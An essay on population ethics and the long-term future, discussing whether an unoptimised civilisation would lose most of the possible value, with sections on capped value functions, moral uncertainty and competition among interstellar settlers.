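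A civilisation that didn't know the right answers could divide its galaxies among the possible ones, but this works badly when errors multiply. Five questions with two possible answers each give 32 combinations. If only the correct combination has any value, an even split puts one thirty-second of the resources to good use, no better than the average in the toy model.

### Futures worth less than nothing

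The product can't fall below zero, because none of its factors can. It therefore can't represent futures worse than extinction, such as those in which digital minds live in misery across the galaxy or settlers spread suffering wildlife from star to star.

Letting every factor run from −1 to 1 wouldn't fix the problem, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive value. A better repair would keep four of the factors between 0 and 1, as amplifiers such as scale and efficiency, and let only the fifth, the quality of what they amplify, be negative. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, the average future is worth the same as extinction, and half of all futures are worse. That range is only illustrative, and a realistic one would have to come from estimates of net suffering. Raising any factor always helps in the original model, but in the repaired one a larger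 or more efficient civilisation is better only if quality is positive, and a mistake about quality can make the future worse than extinction.

### Losing human values or failing to improve them

People with ordinary human values could make every mistake described so far. An older argument, about what would happen if those values disappeared, comes from *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from AI. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

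Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom replays a single optimised experience forever. Another wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky writes, though he adds that not every blow would have this effect. He argues that even a clever mind needn't get bored, because human boredom is a quirk of our evolution. In his view, most goal-seeking minds would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it.

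In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. But he also says that we might want to be friends with aliens who evolved just these three qualities. This suggests that a wider range of futures could be valuable than his claims about detailed inheritance imply.

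Yudkowsky's first example is also very close to hedonium, the hedonist's ideal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that some of his own friends endorse endless repetition, or lives inside experience machines, and would therefore ruin the future by Yudkowsky's standards. In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the general argument, two sets of values can agree about everyday choices, but the agreement may break down when a powerful optimiser searches far beyond those choices. The best outcome by one standard could then be no better than a random one by the other. This reasoning applies to humans as well as machines, and even two hedonists would disagree about the best future if they had slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Carlsmith says the argument still needs to explain when and why the agreement breaks down, and he expects plenty of humans to do far better than a universe full of paperclips.

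In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace questions whether an AI with slightly wrong values would make the future worthless. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples leave a value out entirely, which is the kind of error people make when they write descriptions by hand. Someone who describes a face in words may forget the nostrils, whereas a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors and usually produces something very face-like. A reader replied that a system maximising a learned model of human morality would find and exploit the model's bugs. Grace also argues that if an AI doesn't seize control suddenly, people can keep correcting it, much as law and social pressure now restrain corporations. What matters then is whether correction keeps pace with the AI's growing influence. Even if the AI's slightly wrong values became permanent, she thinks the result might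 be a "wondrous utopia" that falls short of the best one.

This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, who predicts a future with almost nothing of value, but it doesn't answer Moorhouse and MacAskill, because a utopia could still be worth only a tenth of the best feasible future.

Yudkowsky's and Grace's arguments concern the loss of human values, though neither wants to freeze those values as they are. Yudkowsky welcomes futures he could never understand, and says that improving on human morals requires a standard of improvement that currently exists only in human brains. But a civilisation could preserve that standard perfectly and never apply it. For example, it might keep digital minds as property for a billion years because nobody reconsidered whether they should be owned. The claim about deliberate optimisation depends on this failure to apply the standard, so examples of lost values, such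 as minds without boredom, do little to support it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers both kinds in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). He ranks four possible rulers of the reachable universe from worst to best: a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals aren't what people would ideally want; a random alien species; humans without superintelligent help; and a friendly superintelligence. He thinks each would probably produce drastically better outcomes than the one before, though he is less sure that humans beat aliens than that aliens beat misaligned AI. Those two comparisons concern the loss of human values, and only the comparison between unaided humans and a friendly superintelligence concerns a failure to improve on them.

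That last comparison is close to true by definition, because Soares assumes that people have solved every problem of aiming the superintelligence at what they would ideally want. His low estimate for unaided humans also includes an 80% chance that aliens, or AI built by aliens, eventually overpower them, which is irrelevant to how well humans would use the galaxies if left alone. His more relevant reason is that working out what the future should look like is very hard, and human brains can hold fewer than ten things in working memory at once, so people who want the best future might still lack the ability to find it.

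Soares sorts outcomes into bins. An outcome counts as "Pretty Good" only if it is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. If value grows in proportion to the number of stars, a common-sense utopia around a single star falls one bin lower, in "Conscious Meh", which extends down to futures no better than an empty universe. Someone who doubts that value keeps growing with the number of stars would rank that utopia much higher.

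## Does the claim hold only if value grows in proportion to resources?

If value levels off as resources grow, a common-sense utopia around a single star might be close to the best possible, so the future could go well without anyone optimising the other galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through the alternatives in the technical part of *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series on improving the futures in which humanity survives. They assume that humanity survives and that people pursue the best outcome no harder than they do today. They call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures would then be very unlikely, say below 1%, and "easygoing" to the extent that such futures would be likely. They think few views are easygoing, and that those few are implausible.

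### Linear views

On a linear view, the value each region of space adds to the total doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere, a property philosophers call separability. Total utilitarianism is the standard example of a linear view. On such a view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left the other galaxies empty would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

Size isn't enough either, because a future's value depends on the share of resources people use multiplied by how efficiently they turn those resources into value. If the best feasible future uses nearly everything nearly perfectly, a civilisation that settles 70% of what it can reach and uses it 70% as well as possible achieves about 49% of the best future's value, just short of being mostly great. How far an unoptimised civilisation would fall short depends on how much more value the best use of resources produces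 than an ordinary use.

Even a classical utilitarian might face diminishing returns in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention three goals that could matter more than filling space with happiness: producing infinite value, trading acausally with distant civilisations, and trading with whoever runs our simulation, if we are in one. People would try the most promising approaches first, so each further galaxy would add less. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that someone would still have to aim at something very unusual. That's true, but if returns fall steeply, a few people with a few galaxies might achieve most of the value, and what everyone else did would matter much less.

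### The gamble

Linear views have a serious problem that philosophers call "fanaticism", where a tiny chance of enormous value outweighs a certainty of something wonderful. On these views, even a one-in-a-billion chance of the best feasible future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a milder gamble, with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, this gamble is worth nearly 10^17 times as much as the utopia. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi report that they find it intuitive that no future is good enough to justify even a 99.9% risk of painless extinction when common-sense utopia is available for certain.

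One reply separates what is better from what people are permitted to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could hold a linear view about value and also think it very wrong to take such risks with other people's lives. But that person would still hope that humanity takes a 99.999% risk of extinction. That is hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that something seems wrong with the evaluation itself.

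Another reply changes the rule for choosing under uncertainty. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that when people are uncertain enough, for other reasons, about how good their options are, a rule based on stochastic dominance keeps most of the plausible verdicts of expected value and avoids most of its trouble with tiny probabilities. Whether one chance in 100,000 is tiny enough presumably depends on how much other uncertainty there is. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill define "half as good" through gambles that obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so anyone who drops those axioms needs another way to measure how far a future falls short.

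### A cap on the value of the universe

Putting a ceiling on value would avoid the gamble. MacAskill and Assadi describe a bounded total utilitarianism that adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but flattens out below some limit. For a concrete case, let *x* be the amount of wellbeing, measured in common-sense utopias, and let value be

*x* / (1 + *x*).

In an otherwise empty universe, one utopia is worth 0.5, halfway to the limit, and a second adds only 0.17.

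But the universe is probably not otherwise empty. On leading cosmological theories, the part we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which may be infinite, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the rest very likely contains a vast number of alien civilisations. If the wellbeing elsewhere amounts to a million utopias, our second utopia adds 99.9998% as much value as our first, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. So if the rest of the universe contains far more wellbeing than our descendants could produce, a cap on total value barely affects how we should compare our own possible futures, and the view is linear in practice.

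Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove something similar for many views that don't simply add up wellbeing. In their example, ten billion people exist, each with a wellbeing of 1, and the choice is between raising them all to 2 and creating *n* extra people at 1.5. On average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing, raising the existing people is better however large *n* is. But if there are also 10^20 people elsewhere whom nobody can affect, with an average wellbeing of 1, creating new people is better once *n* passes about 20 billion. With a large enough background population, an additional life adds value in proportion to how far its wellbeing exceeds the background average, so a future's value grows in proportion to the number of such lives it contains.

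The same result holds for "variable-value" views, which lie between the total and average views, and for many egalitarian ones. The result doesn't guarantee that a bigger future is better. If most creatures elsewhere are better off than our descendants, average utilitarianism implies that settling the galaxies would make things worse, and that filling more of them would be worse still. Tarsney and Thomas limit their proofs to finite populations, so an infinite universe needs separate treatment.

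I think this makes capping the value of the whole universe an unattractive way to defend common-sense utopia. People want a cap because a free and happy world seems like enough. But with a universe-wide cap, whether it is enough depends on how many aliens there are. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that alien civilisations or ancient societies should affect what we ought to do today.

### A cap on the difference humanity makes

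Alternatively, we could cap the value of the difference that Earth's descendants make to the universe, so that what aliens do doesn't count towards the cap. The cap has to fall within a fairly narrow range. If it is very high, value is nearly proportional to resources across everything we could reach, and if humanity is already close to it, there is little to gain from a long future.

How such a view combines good things with bad ones also matters. A view that aggregates separately applies the cap to the goods and to the bads, then adds the results. With *g* units of goods, *b* units of bads and a capped function *v*, the total is *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*). A view that aggregates jointly subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the cap, so the total is *v*(*g* − *b*).

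The Forethought essay compares a future that has 10 units of goods and 1 of bads with one that has 5 units of goods and no bads. If *v* is *x*/(1 + *x*) for goods, and its mirror image for bads, then:

- Separate aggregation gives the mixed future 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the pure one 0.83, so the pure future is better.
- Joint aggregation gives the mixed future *v*(9) = 0.90 and the pure one 0.83, so the mixed future is better.

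The results of the two methods differ much more when a civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems, as the following table shows for the same function. One unit of bads is now one star system that is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good.

| Star systems of bads, out of 10^22 | Value, aggregated separately | Value, aggregated jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | just under 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
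| 1% of them | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly half | 0 | 0 |

On the separate view, a single bad star system is enough to keep the future from being mostly great, because the goods reached their ceiling long ago and the other 10^22 star systems can't make up for it. One part in 10^22 of the world's total wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. They conclude that separate aggregation is fussy too, though about eliminating bads rather than about using resources perfectly.

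A view that caps the value of goods is even fussier if it doesn't cap bads, and MacAskill and Assadi think bads have no cap. They imagine a solar system full of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Making it ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, whereas making a wonderful society ten times bigger doesn't seem to make it nearly ten times better.

However, the argument for fussiness assumes that the civilisation spreads everywhere. Suppose a millionth of a civilisation's activity goes to bads, however large it grows. On the function above, its value is about 0.5 with one star system, 0.998 with a thousand, 0.5 again with a million and 0.001 with a billion. A civilisation that stopped at a thousand star systems would be almost as good as possible, even if nobody in it had looked for optimonium. It would need to keep bads rare and stop growing, and people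 could do both out of ordinary decency and caution. So separate aggregation supports the claim that a huge civilisation could easily lose most of the value, but gives much less support to the claim that someone must aim at the best.

### Subtracting bads before applying the cap

An unoptimised future easily comes close to the best on only one family of views, those that combine joint aggregation with a low cap on the difference humanity itself makes. Whether 1% or 40% of star systems were bad, the surplus of goods over bads would be far more than enough to reach the cap. Waste hardly matters either, because a civilisation could use resources a thousand times less efficiently than possible and still have more than enough. If such a view is right, humanity would achieve nearly all the possible value by surviving and keeping a reasonable balance of good over bad.

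Capping the value of the surplus of goods over bads leads to a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". A future could contain a million galaxies of bads, exactly cancelled by some larger number of galaxies of goods, and so be worth the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make this future mostly great, because a surplus of one utopia is at least halfway to the cap. It is hard to believe that one star could make that difference while a million galaxies of misery stayed the same.

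A variable-value view avoids the jump. In its simplest form, it multiplies average wellbeing by a capped function of population size, and happy people around one more star barely change the average across millions of galaxies. But value is still proportional to average wellbeing, so if people live a tenth as well as they could, the future has about a tenth of the value it could have had, however many people there are. On this view, extra scale eventually adds little value, but it remains open how much better the best lives would be than ordinary ones.

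Capping humanity's difference also conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances, and humanity has two options:

- Option A adds 10 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 10 or 20.
- Option B adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 and adds 1 if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 21 or 11.

Option B is better for the universe, since it offers equal chances of 11 and 21 instead of 10 and 20. But when the same capped function is applied to what humanity adds, A scores 0.91 and B only 0.73, because most of the 21 adds little once the function nears its cap. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that preferences like this conflict with benevolence, understood as a desire that the world be better. They show that people who dislike risk in the difference they personally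 make can together bring about a result that is worse by everyone's standards of goodness.

The EA Forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes several ways to repair the view, including sorting each option's possible outcomes before comparing them. In the example, 11 would then be compared with 10 and 21 with 20, so B would win. The post concedes that most of its repairs let the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, and that they could favour long shots even more than plain expected value does. The second effect would bring back the problem the cap was supposed to solve.

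The remaining difficulty is that if goods have a low cap and bads have none, the worst feasible future is more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best is above it. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that a chance of only about one in 10^22 of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Capping the bads too avoids this, but then more suffering hardly counts near the cap. It could therefore be worth accepting a 50% chance of adding an arbitrarily vast amount of suffering for a 50% chance of adding enough goods to cancel the suffering that already exists.

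These are good reasons to doubt the easygoing view, but I don't think they refute it. Linear views lead to the 0.001% gamble, which many people will find at least as hard to accept as scale tipping. And someone who cares about what humanity makes of its own part of the universe may not mind violating a principle about the universe as a whole.

### No duty to create, and no scale

Many people think that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. On the strongest version of this view, an additional happy life doesn't improve the world, so leaving 20 billion galaxies empty is no loss, and scale is no reason to settle them. If settlement happens anyway, it still matters how well the settlers live, and most people with this view agree that there is reason not to create miserable lives.

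This view is hard to express in numbers. Suppose creating Ann with a wellbeing of 50 and creating her with a wellbeing of 80 are each exactly as good as not creating her. Then creating her with 50 should be exactly as good as creating her with 80, but Ann is better off with 80. One way to avoid this result is to say that creating her is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as not creating her, which means some outcomes can't be ranked against each other.

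Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside, along with those that reject the idea of impartial goodness altogether, but they don't call them unreasonable. Their conclusion that most plausible views are fussy therefore covers only views that fit their numerical scale, and much of ordinary moral thinking may not fit it.

Tarsney and Thomas mention that some views of this kind can be represented by a set of value functions, with one outcome counting as better only when every function agrees. If the set contains both a linear function and a low-capped one, a common-sense utopia is negligible on the linear function and mostly great on the capped one. There would then be no definite answer to whether an unoptimised future loses most of the value.

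### Dividing confidence between views

Few people are certain which of these views is right. The Forethought essay considers someone who splits their credence equally among three views: a linear view, one that caps value above and below, and a jointly aggregating one that caps it only above. In the table below, the last two columns average these views in different ways. I calculated the figures in those columns from the essay's numbers, except for 0.533.

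| | Linear | Capped above and below | Capped above only | Average as given | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,334 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.87 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 | −6,667 |

The simplest method is to average the numbers as they stand, which gives common-sense utopia a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this is as good as a 54% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. 53% would be closer, but common-sense utopia is mostly great on either figure.

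But this method assumes that all three views agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best feasible future, and we don't have to assume that. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest looking instead for outcomes on which two views seem to agree. The linear view and the view capped only above both put no limit on how bad a future can be, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both, which means multiplying the whole linear column by 10,000. The two capped views share a ceiling, so their numbers stay the same. After rescaling, common-sense utopia is worth 0.87 out of 3,334, or about 0.03% of the best feasible future.

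The choice of method for combining views about value can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures, the plain average is about 0.53 for the safety-focused option and −333 for the upside-focused one. After rescaling, the values are about 167 and 1,667, which favours the upside-focused option. Another method, which gives every view the same variance in value across possible outcomes, makes the two nearly equal, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead.

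Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the plain average because it makes the weight of a moral view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the plain average would have had to cut the weight of linear views to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. On the methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, more is at stake on the linear view than on the capped ones, so the linear view has the most influence on choices between futures better than extinction.

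That argument against the plain average is persuasive, but the alternative gives linear views a great deal of power. Suppose you give the linear view only 1% of your credence and split the rest evenly. After the same rescaling, common-sense utopia is still worth less than 1% of the best feasible future. Someone who rejected linear views because they let tiny chances outweigh near-certainties would find a small chance that linear views are true settling the matter anyway. There is also a reply that Moorhouse and MacAskill mention themselves. A person who held a linear view, and didn't yet know what the world was like, would most want influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours. If we share out influence between moral views on that basis, linear views get very little of it here. (People who really hold linear and capped views might also trade with each other, since they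 want different things from the same galaxies.)

### A tiny fraction can still be wonderful

All these fractions compare a future with the best feasible one. Fin Moorhouse, answering questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, warned of a "missing mood", because calling a future a minute fraction of the best makes it sound barren even if it is far better than the present. Its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far. When astronomers found that the universe was a billion times larger than they had thought, common-sense utopia became, on a linear view, a billion times smaller as a fraction of what was possible, but nobody living in it would have been any worse off.

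A reader in the same thread leaned towards total hedonistic utilitarianism and accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target. He still thought that society should try to become the kind that reliably moves towards better futures, instead of aiming for one narrow target it will probably miss. On a linear view, whether he is right depends on the probabilities. A guaranteed future worth 0.0001 of the best feasible one might be splendid, but raising the chance of the best feasible future by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth ten times as much.

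## Would competition for space leave room for deliberate optimisation?

Settlers can put a galaxy to its best use only if they have resources to spare. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out how competition could leave them with none to spare.

In Hanson's model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow there for a while, and then launch "seeds" towards further oases. The first to land owns the oasis, because it is hard to enforce a claim to a star that nobody has reached. Colonies have different goals, or can develop them, and each is free to pursue its own. Hanson also assumes that expansion goes on long enough for small differences in speed to add up. The colonists at the frontier are then those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever their founders wanted.

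These colonists keep no surplus. On average, only one of the seeds that a frontier oasis launches survives to settle another. If two regularly survived, a colony could pull ahead by launching a little earlier with fewer seeds, and colonists would keep making that trade until no surplus remained. They would also devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. If a trillion seeds must leave for one to arrive, and the danger is the same at every point of the journey, then halving the danger means that only a million must leave. A colony would accept using a million times the resources on each seed to halve the danger.

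Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting a star's light or extracting its mass may take too long for colonists in a hurry. He thought this could explain why the sky looks unused even if a wave of colonisation once passed through. It also means that the first wave might leave a great deal behind. A slower wave of colonists with different preferences could use what remained, and at 79% of the first wave's speed it would cover about half the volume. Hanson didn't model such waves, and called this perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis.

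Selection can also operate without a race to colonise space. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines people who run as software and save money by replacing parts of their minds with efficient standard modules, until the economy is still busy but nobody in it is conscious. In another scenario, minds that only work displace minds that devote some resources to play and pleasure. He argues that under some conditions the only remedy is a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could change the kinds of mind that prosper. Hanson (2003), writing on a mailing list, likewise held that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe.

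### Expand first, live well later

These arguments assume that caring about anything besides expansion costs a civilisation ground. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, argued that the cost would be tiny. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. His argument goes roughly like this:

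1. A von Neumann probe needs an artificial intelligence, star charts and a vast library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data.
2. Instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to that. (A billionth of an exabyte is a gigabyte.)
3. Propulsion, shielding and factories probably weigh far more than the data store, so the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth.
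4. While the Locusts travel 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians fall 0.01 light-years behind. They arrive about four days late, and meteorites, supernovas and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more.
5. The Eudaimonians can therefore expand at close to top speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn to producing welfare.

The Eudaimonians would waste some resources too. Early on, they would take whole solar systems apart if the extra speed gained them more than they lost. But suppose burning a galaxy gains half a galaxy on average. The Locusts would still burn it, while the Eudaimonians would keep theirs and be half a galaxy better off, by their own standards, than if they had burned it. As the reachable universe fills up, burning resources for speed gains less and less, and nobody who wants good lives has any reason to burn the last systems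 settled.

Shulman suggests that a civilisation could instruct its probes to obey further orders travelling behind the frontier, without specifying what a good life is. It could then launch before it knew what optimonium was and work on the question for billions of years. This largely answers one reader's objection that it would be bizarre to dictate values to beings so far in the future. But it makes a dictatorship at home more dangerous, since a dictator who gained control of the orders would also control the galaxies.

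### Why the edge of the reachable universe matters

A small enough handicap would never let the Locusts overtake the Eudaimonians, because probes can reach only about 16.5 billion light-years. If space were infinite and probes could reach all of it, any handicap would eventually be enough. Suppose the two civilisations begin ten light-years apart, so that each has a ten-light-year lead on its own side. With a handicap of a trillionth, the Eudaimonians would lose their lead only after ten trillion light-years, roughly 600 times farther than probes can reach.

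Even a handicap of a billionth would end the lead after 10 billion light-years, and about 78% of the reachable volume lies further out than that. In a race this close, with no luck involved, the handicap must stay below about 0.6 billionths for the lead to last throughout that volume. Luck makes this requirement much looser, because if accidents shift arrival times by thousands of years, a delay of a decade or two hardly changes who gets there first.

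The limited distance also leaves selection less time to work. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so they go through many generations. *Space races* (Anders Sandberg, 2018) contrasts this with sending probes directly to distant galaxies, which takes few generations. Some stops would still be worthwhile, because according to Sandberg a probe launched at half the speed of light could travel 86% further if it stopped to accelerate again every billion years. But stops that rare would give selection very little to act on.

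### What extra fuel buys

Locusts gain from burning more only if it makes them faster. Near the speed of light, a small gain in speed takes much more energy. Sandberg's equations imply that a probe travelling at 99.9% of light speed needs about 11 times as much energy as one at 99%, counting the fuel needed to stop. If we ignore the expansion of space, the faster probe reaches a galaxy 10 billion light-years away about 90 million years sooner. That lead would decide a race, so every serious competitor would spend the extra energy.

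Colonisers could send probes to other galaxies at close to light speed using relatively little mass. The largest payload Sandberg mentions is 500 tons. Sending one of those to each of 20 billion galaxies at 99.9% of light speed would use about a seven-thousandth of the mass of the Moon, if engineers could turn mass into energy perfectly and every probe survived. Beyond some speed, dust and gas would destroy the probes, so once everyone reaches that limit, more fuel doesn't help. On this picture, burning whole galaxies for speed is mostly pointless, and the race would leave most of the shared resources unused. If the journey is very dangerous, though, the number of spare probes needed rises exponentially with distance, and the mass required could become enormous.

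Sandberg finds that below the speed limit, if both sides can see each other's actions, the richer side wins everything. The richer side sends equally heavy probes to the same places and uses its surplus to make them slightly faster. Values don't affect this result. Eudaimonians with more resources could shut the Locusts out completely, but if they used half their solar system's resources to support happy lives before launching, they might lose every galaxy.

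### Keeping to the plan

Hanson replied under Shulman's post and accepted the basic logic that people who control a large part of the initial frontier can end up with a large part of whatever remains unburned, as long as they first compete as hard as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another comment answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That seems right about the journey, but the founders would still have to be patient enough to design such a probe and put off the benefits.

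Another reader worried that goals would mutate, and that mutants which dropped the payload would spread faster. Shulman had pointed out that computers can compare redundant copies of their data and use error-correcting codes. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, a majority vote among three copies fails only about three times in a trillion. Living things have nothing as reliable. Error correction removes one source of the variation that Hanson's selection needs, but it doesn't remove the differences between the groups that launch.

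It also can't stop a mind from changing its own goals through learning. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, describes how competition could favour such changes. Agents who come to value growth or power for its own sake, after first wanting it as a means, may have an advantage. Agents who don't care whether their values drift also don't spend resources on preventing it. Shulman's billionth covers storing the instructions, but supervising intelligent machines for billions of years could take many more resources, and nobody has estimated how many.

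### Holding on to what you have

The same reader thought settlers might need all their resources for defence. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. The need for defence might spoil very slow plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that computers can do more with the same energy. But settlers could at least use their resources quickly.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a settled system, because the defenders could turn their matter into energy and let it escape, so an invader would spend resources and gain none. This should deter Locusts, who want resources, but not someone who wanted the defenders gone.

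A commenter under the transcript of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, and concluded that leaving Locusts alone might lose about 20% of the future's value. That understates the loss, because even if defence is perfect, Locusts keep whatever they reach first. Shulman notes that an even split with no waste could be only half as good as a universe with no Locusts. The most efficient structures may also be too large to dodge an attack, so defenders would have to build less productive ones.

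The commenter also raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. Based on what well-informed people had told him, he thought it about 40% likely that someone in our universe could trigger it. If so, even a group with few resources could destroy everything, and winning the race for galaxies would not protect anyone, so someone would have to police every settled system.

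### Who would pay for it?

A probe that creates happiness in another galaxy brings its builders no benefit, and a pure replicator, or "Locust", is simpler to build. Shulman answered that the first launches would require a huge mobilisation of resources, and that sending out Locusts would not excite people. Probes with a purpose beyond replication could offer defence, scientific information and, within our own galaxy, material goods, since slow freighters could bring mass home over many millions of years.

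The reader doubted that this would lead to hedonium, because investors might prefer private digital paradises, some of which could include sentient beings who suffer for the owner's entertainment. Shulman thought that people like to create happiness when it takes few resources, and that a passionate minority could offset a much larger amount of suffering. The reader ended up somewhat less pessimistic. Neither had evidence about what founders would choose, but the exchange does show that founders could have enough resources to carry a payload and still choose not to.

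### Competitors who won't bargain

Carlsmith separates two worries about competition that people often conflate. The first is that competition leaves everyone worse off. In a standard economic model, each competitor's share of a prize equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals then each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they waste half of it to get an even split they could have agreed on without spending anything. If both want to use the galaxies for something, both gain from an agreement to stop competing, and Carlsmith is optimistic that our descendants could often make such agreements.

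Locusts won't agree, because they want to burn resources to expand. This illustrates his second problem, where good values are themselves a handicap. Shulman's argument relies on what the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they use the winnings. Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. The winning strategy might involve lying, tyranny or mass suffering, which good people would refuse to copy. Good people might also have fragile humans to protect, and reckless rivals might gain ground while more careful people stopped to think.

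The list covers more than Shulman's example does. The Eudaimonians lose only four days because their values affect only what happens after the race. Someone who objects to mistreating the minds that run the probes has values that apply during the race, and could lose far more than a trillionth by acting on them. Deliberate optimisation would then survive most easily among people who will do anything now for a good result later, and followers of many moral traditions would not trust such people with a galaxy.

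Carlsmith admits that picking Locusts as the opponent is slightly unfair, since he can choose any values that beat good ones. Real competitors may never include a pure Locust. He also doubts that a universe of Locusts would be mindless. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they might be conscious if any sufficiently capable mind is. Still, he concludes that the best futures probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least to keep Locust-like values from spreading.

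Carlsmith finds that prospect frightening, because a power able to prevent Locusts could also impose tyranny or permanent stagnation. Even if prevention succeeded, a restrained civilisation would probably lose to any alien Locusts it met that were already fully grown, though he guesses that life is rare enough for us to meet nobody.

If Shulman is right about the costs, competitors in the race keep roughly the shares they start with. Groups that hold 5% of the initial frontier and expand as fast as the rest would end up with about 5% of the reachable resources. If the best use of resources is far better than an ordinary one, that 5% could supply most of the future's value. But this requires the groups to want the best use, and Shulman simply assumes that his Eudaimonians want good lives. They might never look for anything better than the rich, happy lives they already like.

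## Would people come to aim at the good, or reach it without aiming?

If competition leaves settlers with galaxies to spare, what those galaxies become depends on what their owners want. They might want whatever is best, or they might want something else and come close to the best anyway, in which case nobody would have to optimise for goodness.

A future in which nobody aims at the good could be near-best, but if the best uses of resources are rare, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless some selection process or incentive favoured those uses. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare General Motors, which makes working cars because it is trying to, with the evolution of wings. Hardly any genome codes for working wings, yet they evolved more than once without anyone aiming at them, because they helped animals to reproduce. Moorhouse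 and MacAskill add that a ship's crew can reach an island none of them cares about if they earn a wage for doing their jobs.

### Self-interest

The growth of wealth is an encouraging precedent. Most people in history have wanted riches for themselves and their families, and very few for the whole world. Yet the world is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people can all gain from trade and cooperation. Perhaps people who understand what is good for them will make the whole future good in the same way.

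That might work for the quality of the owners' own lives, but much less well for the number of lives. If ten billion people divided the 10^22 reachable star systems equally, each would get a trillion. A handful would keep anyone in luxury for billions of years, and settling happy strangers around the others would bring the owner no benefit. On a linear view, nearly all the possible value lies in those spare star systems.

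An owner who did populate them might prefer servants to happy strangers. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people can profit from creating beings with poor or even bad lives. Some valuable things, such as unspoilt nature, may not be good for anyone in particular. People can also turn down what is best for them. Even if hedonism is true, many would refuse to become machines for having pleasant experiences, and it's hard to call them unreasonable.

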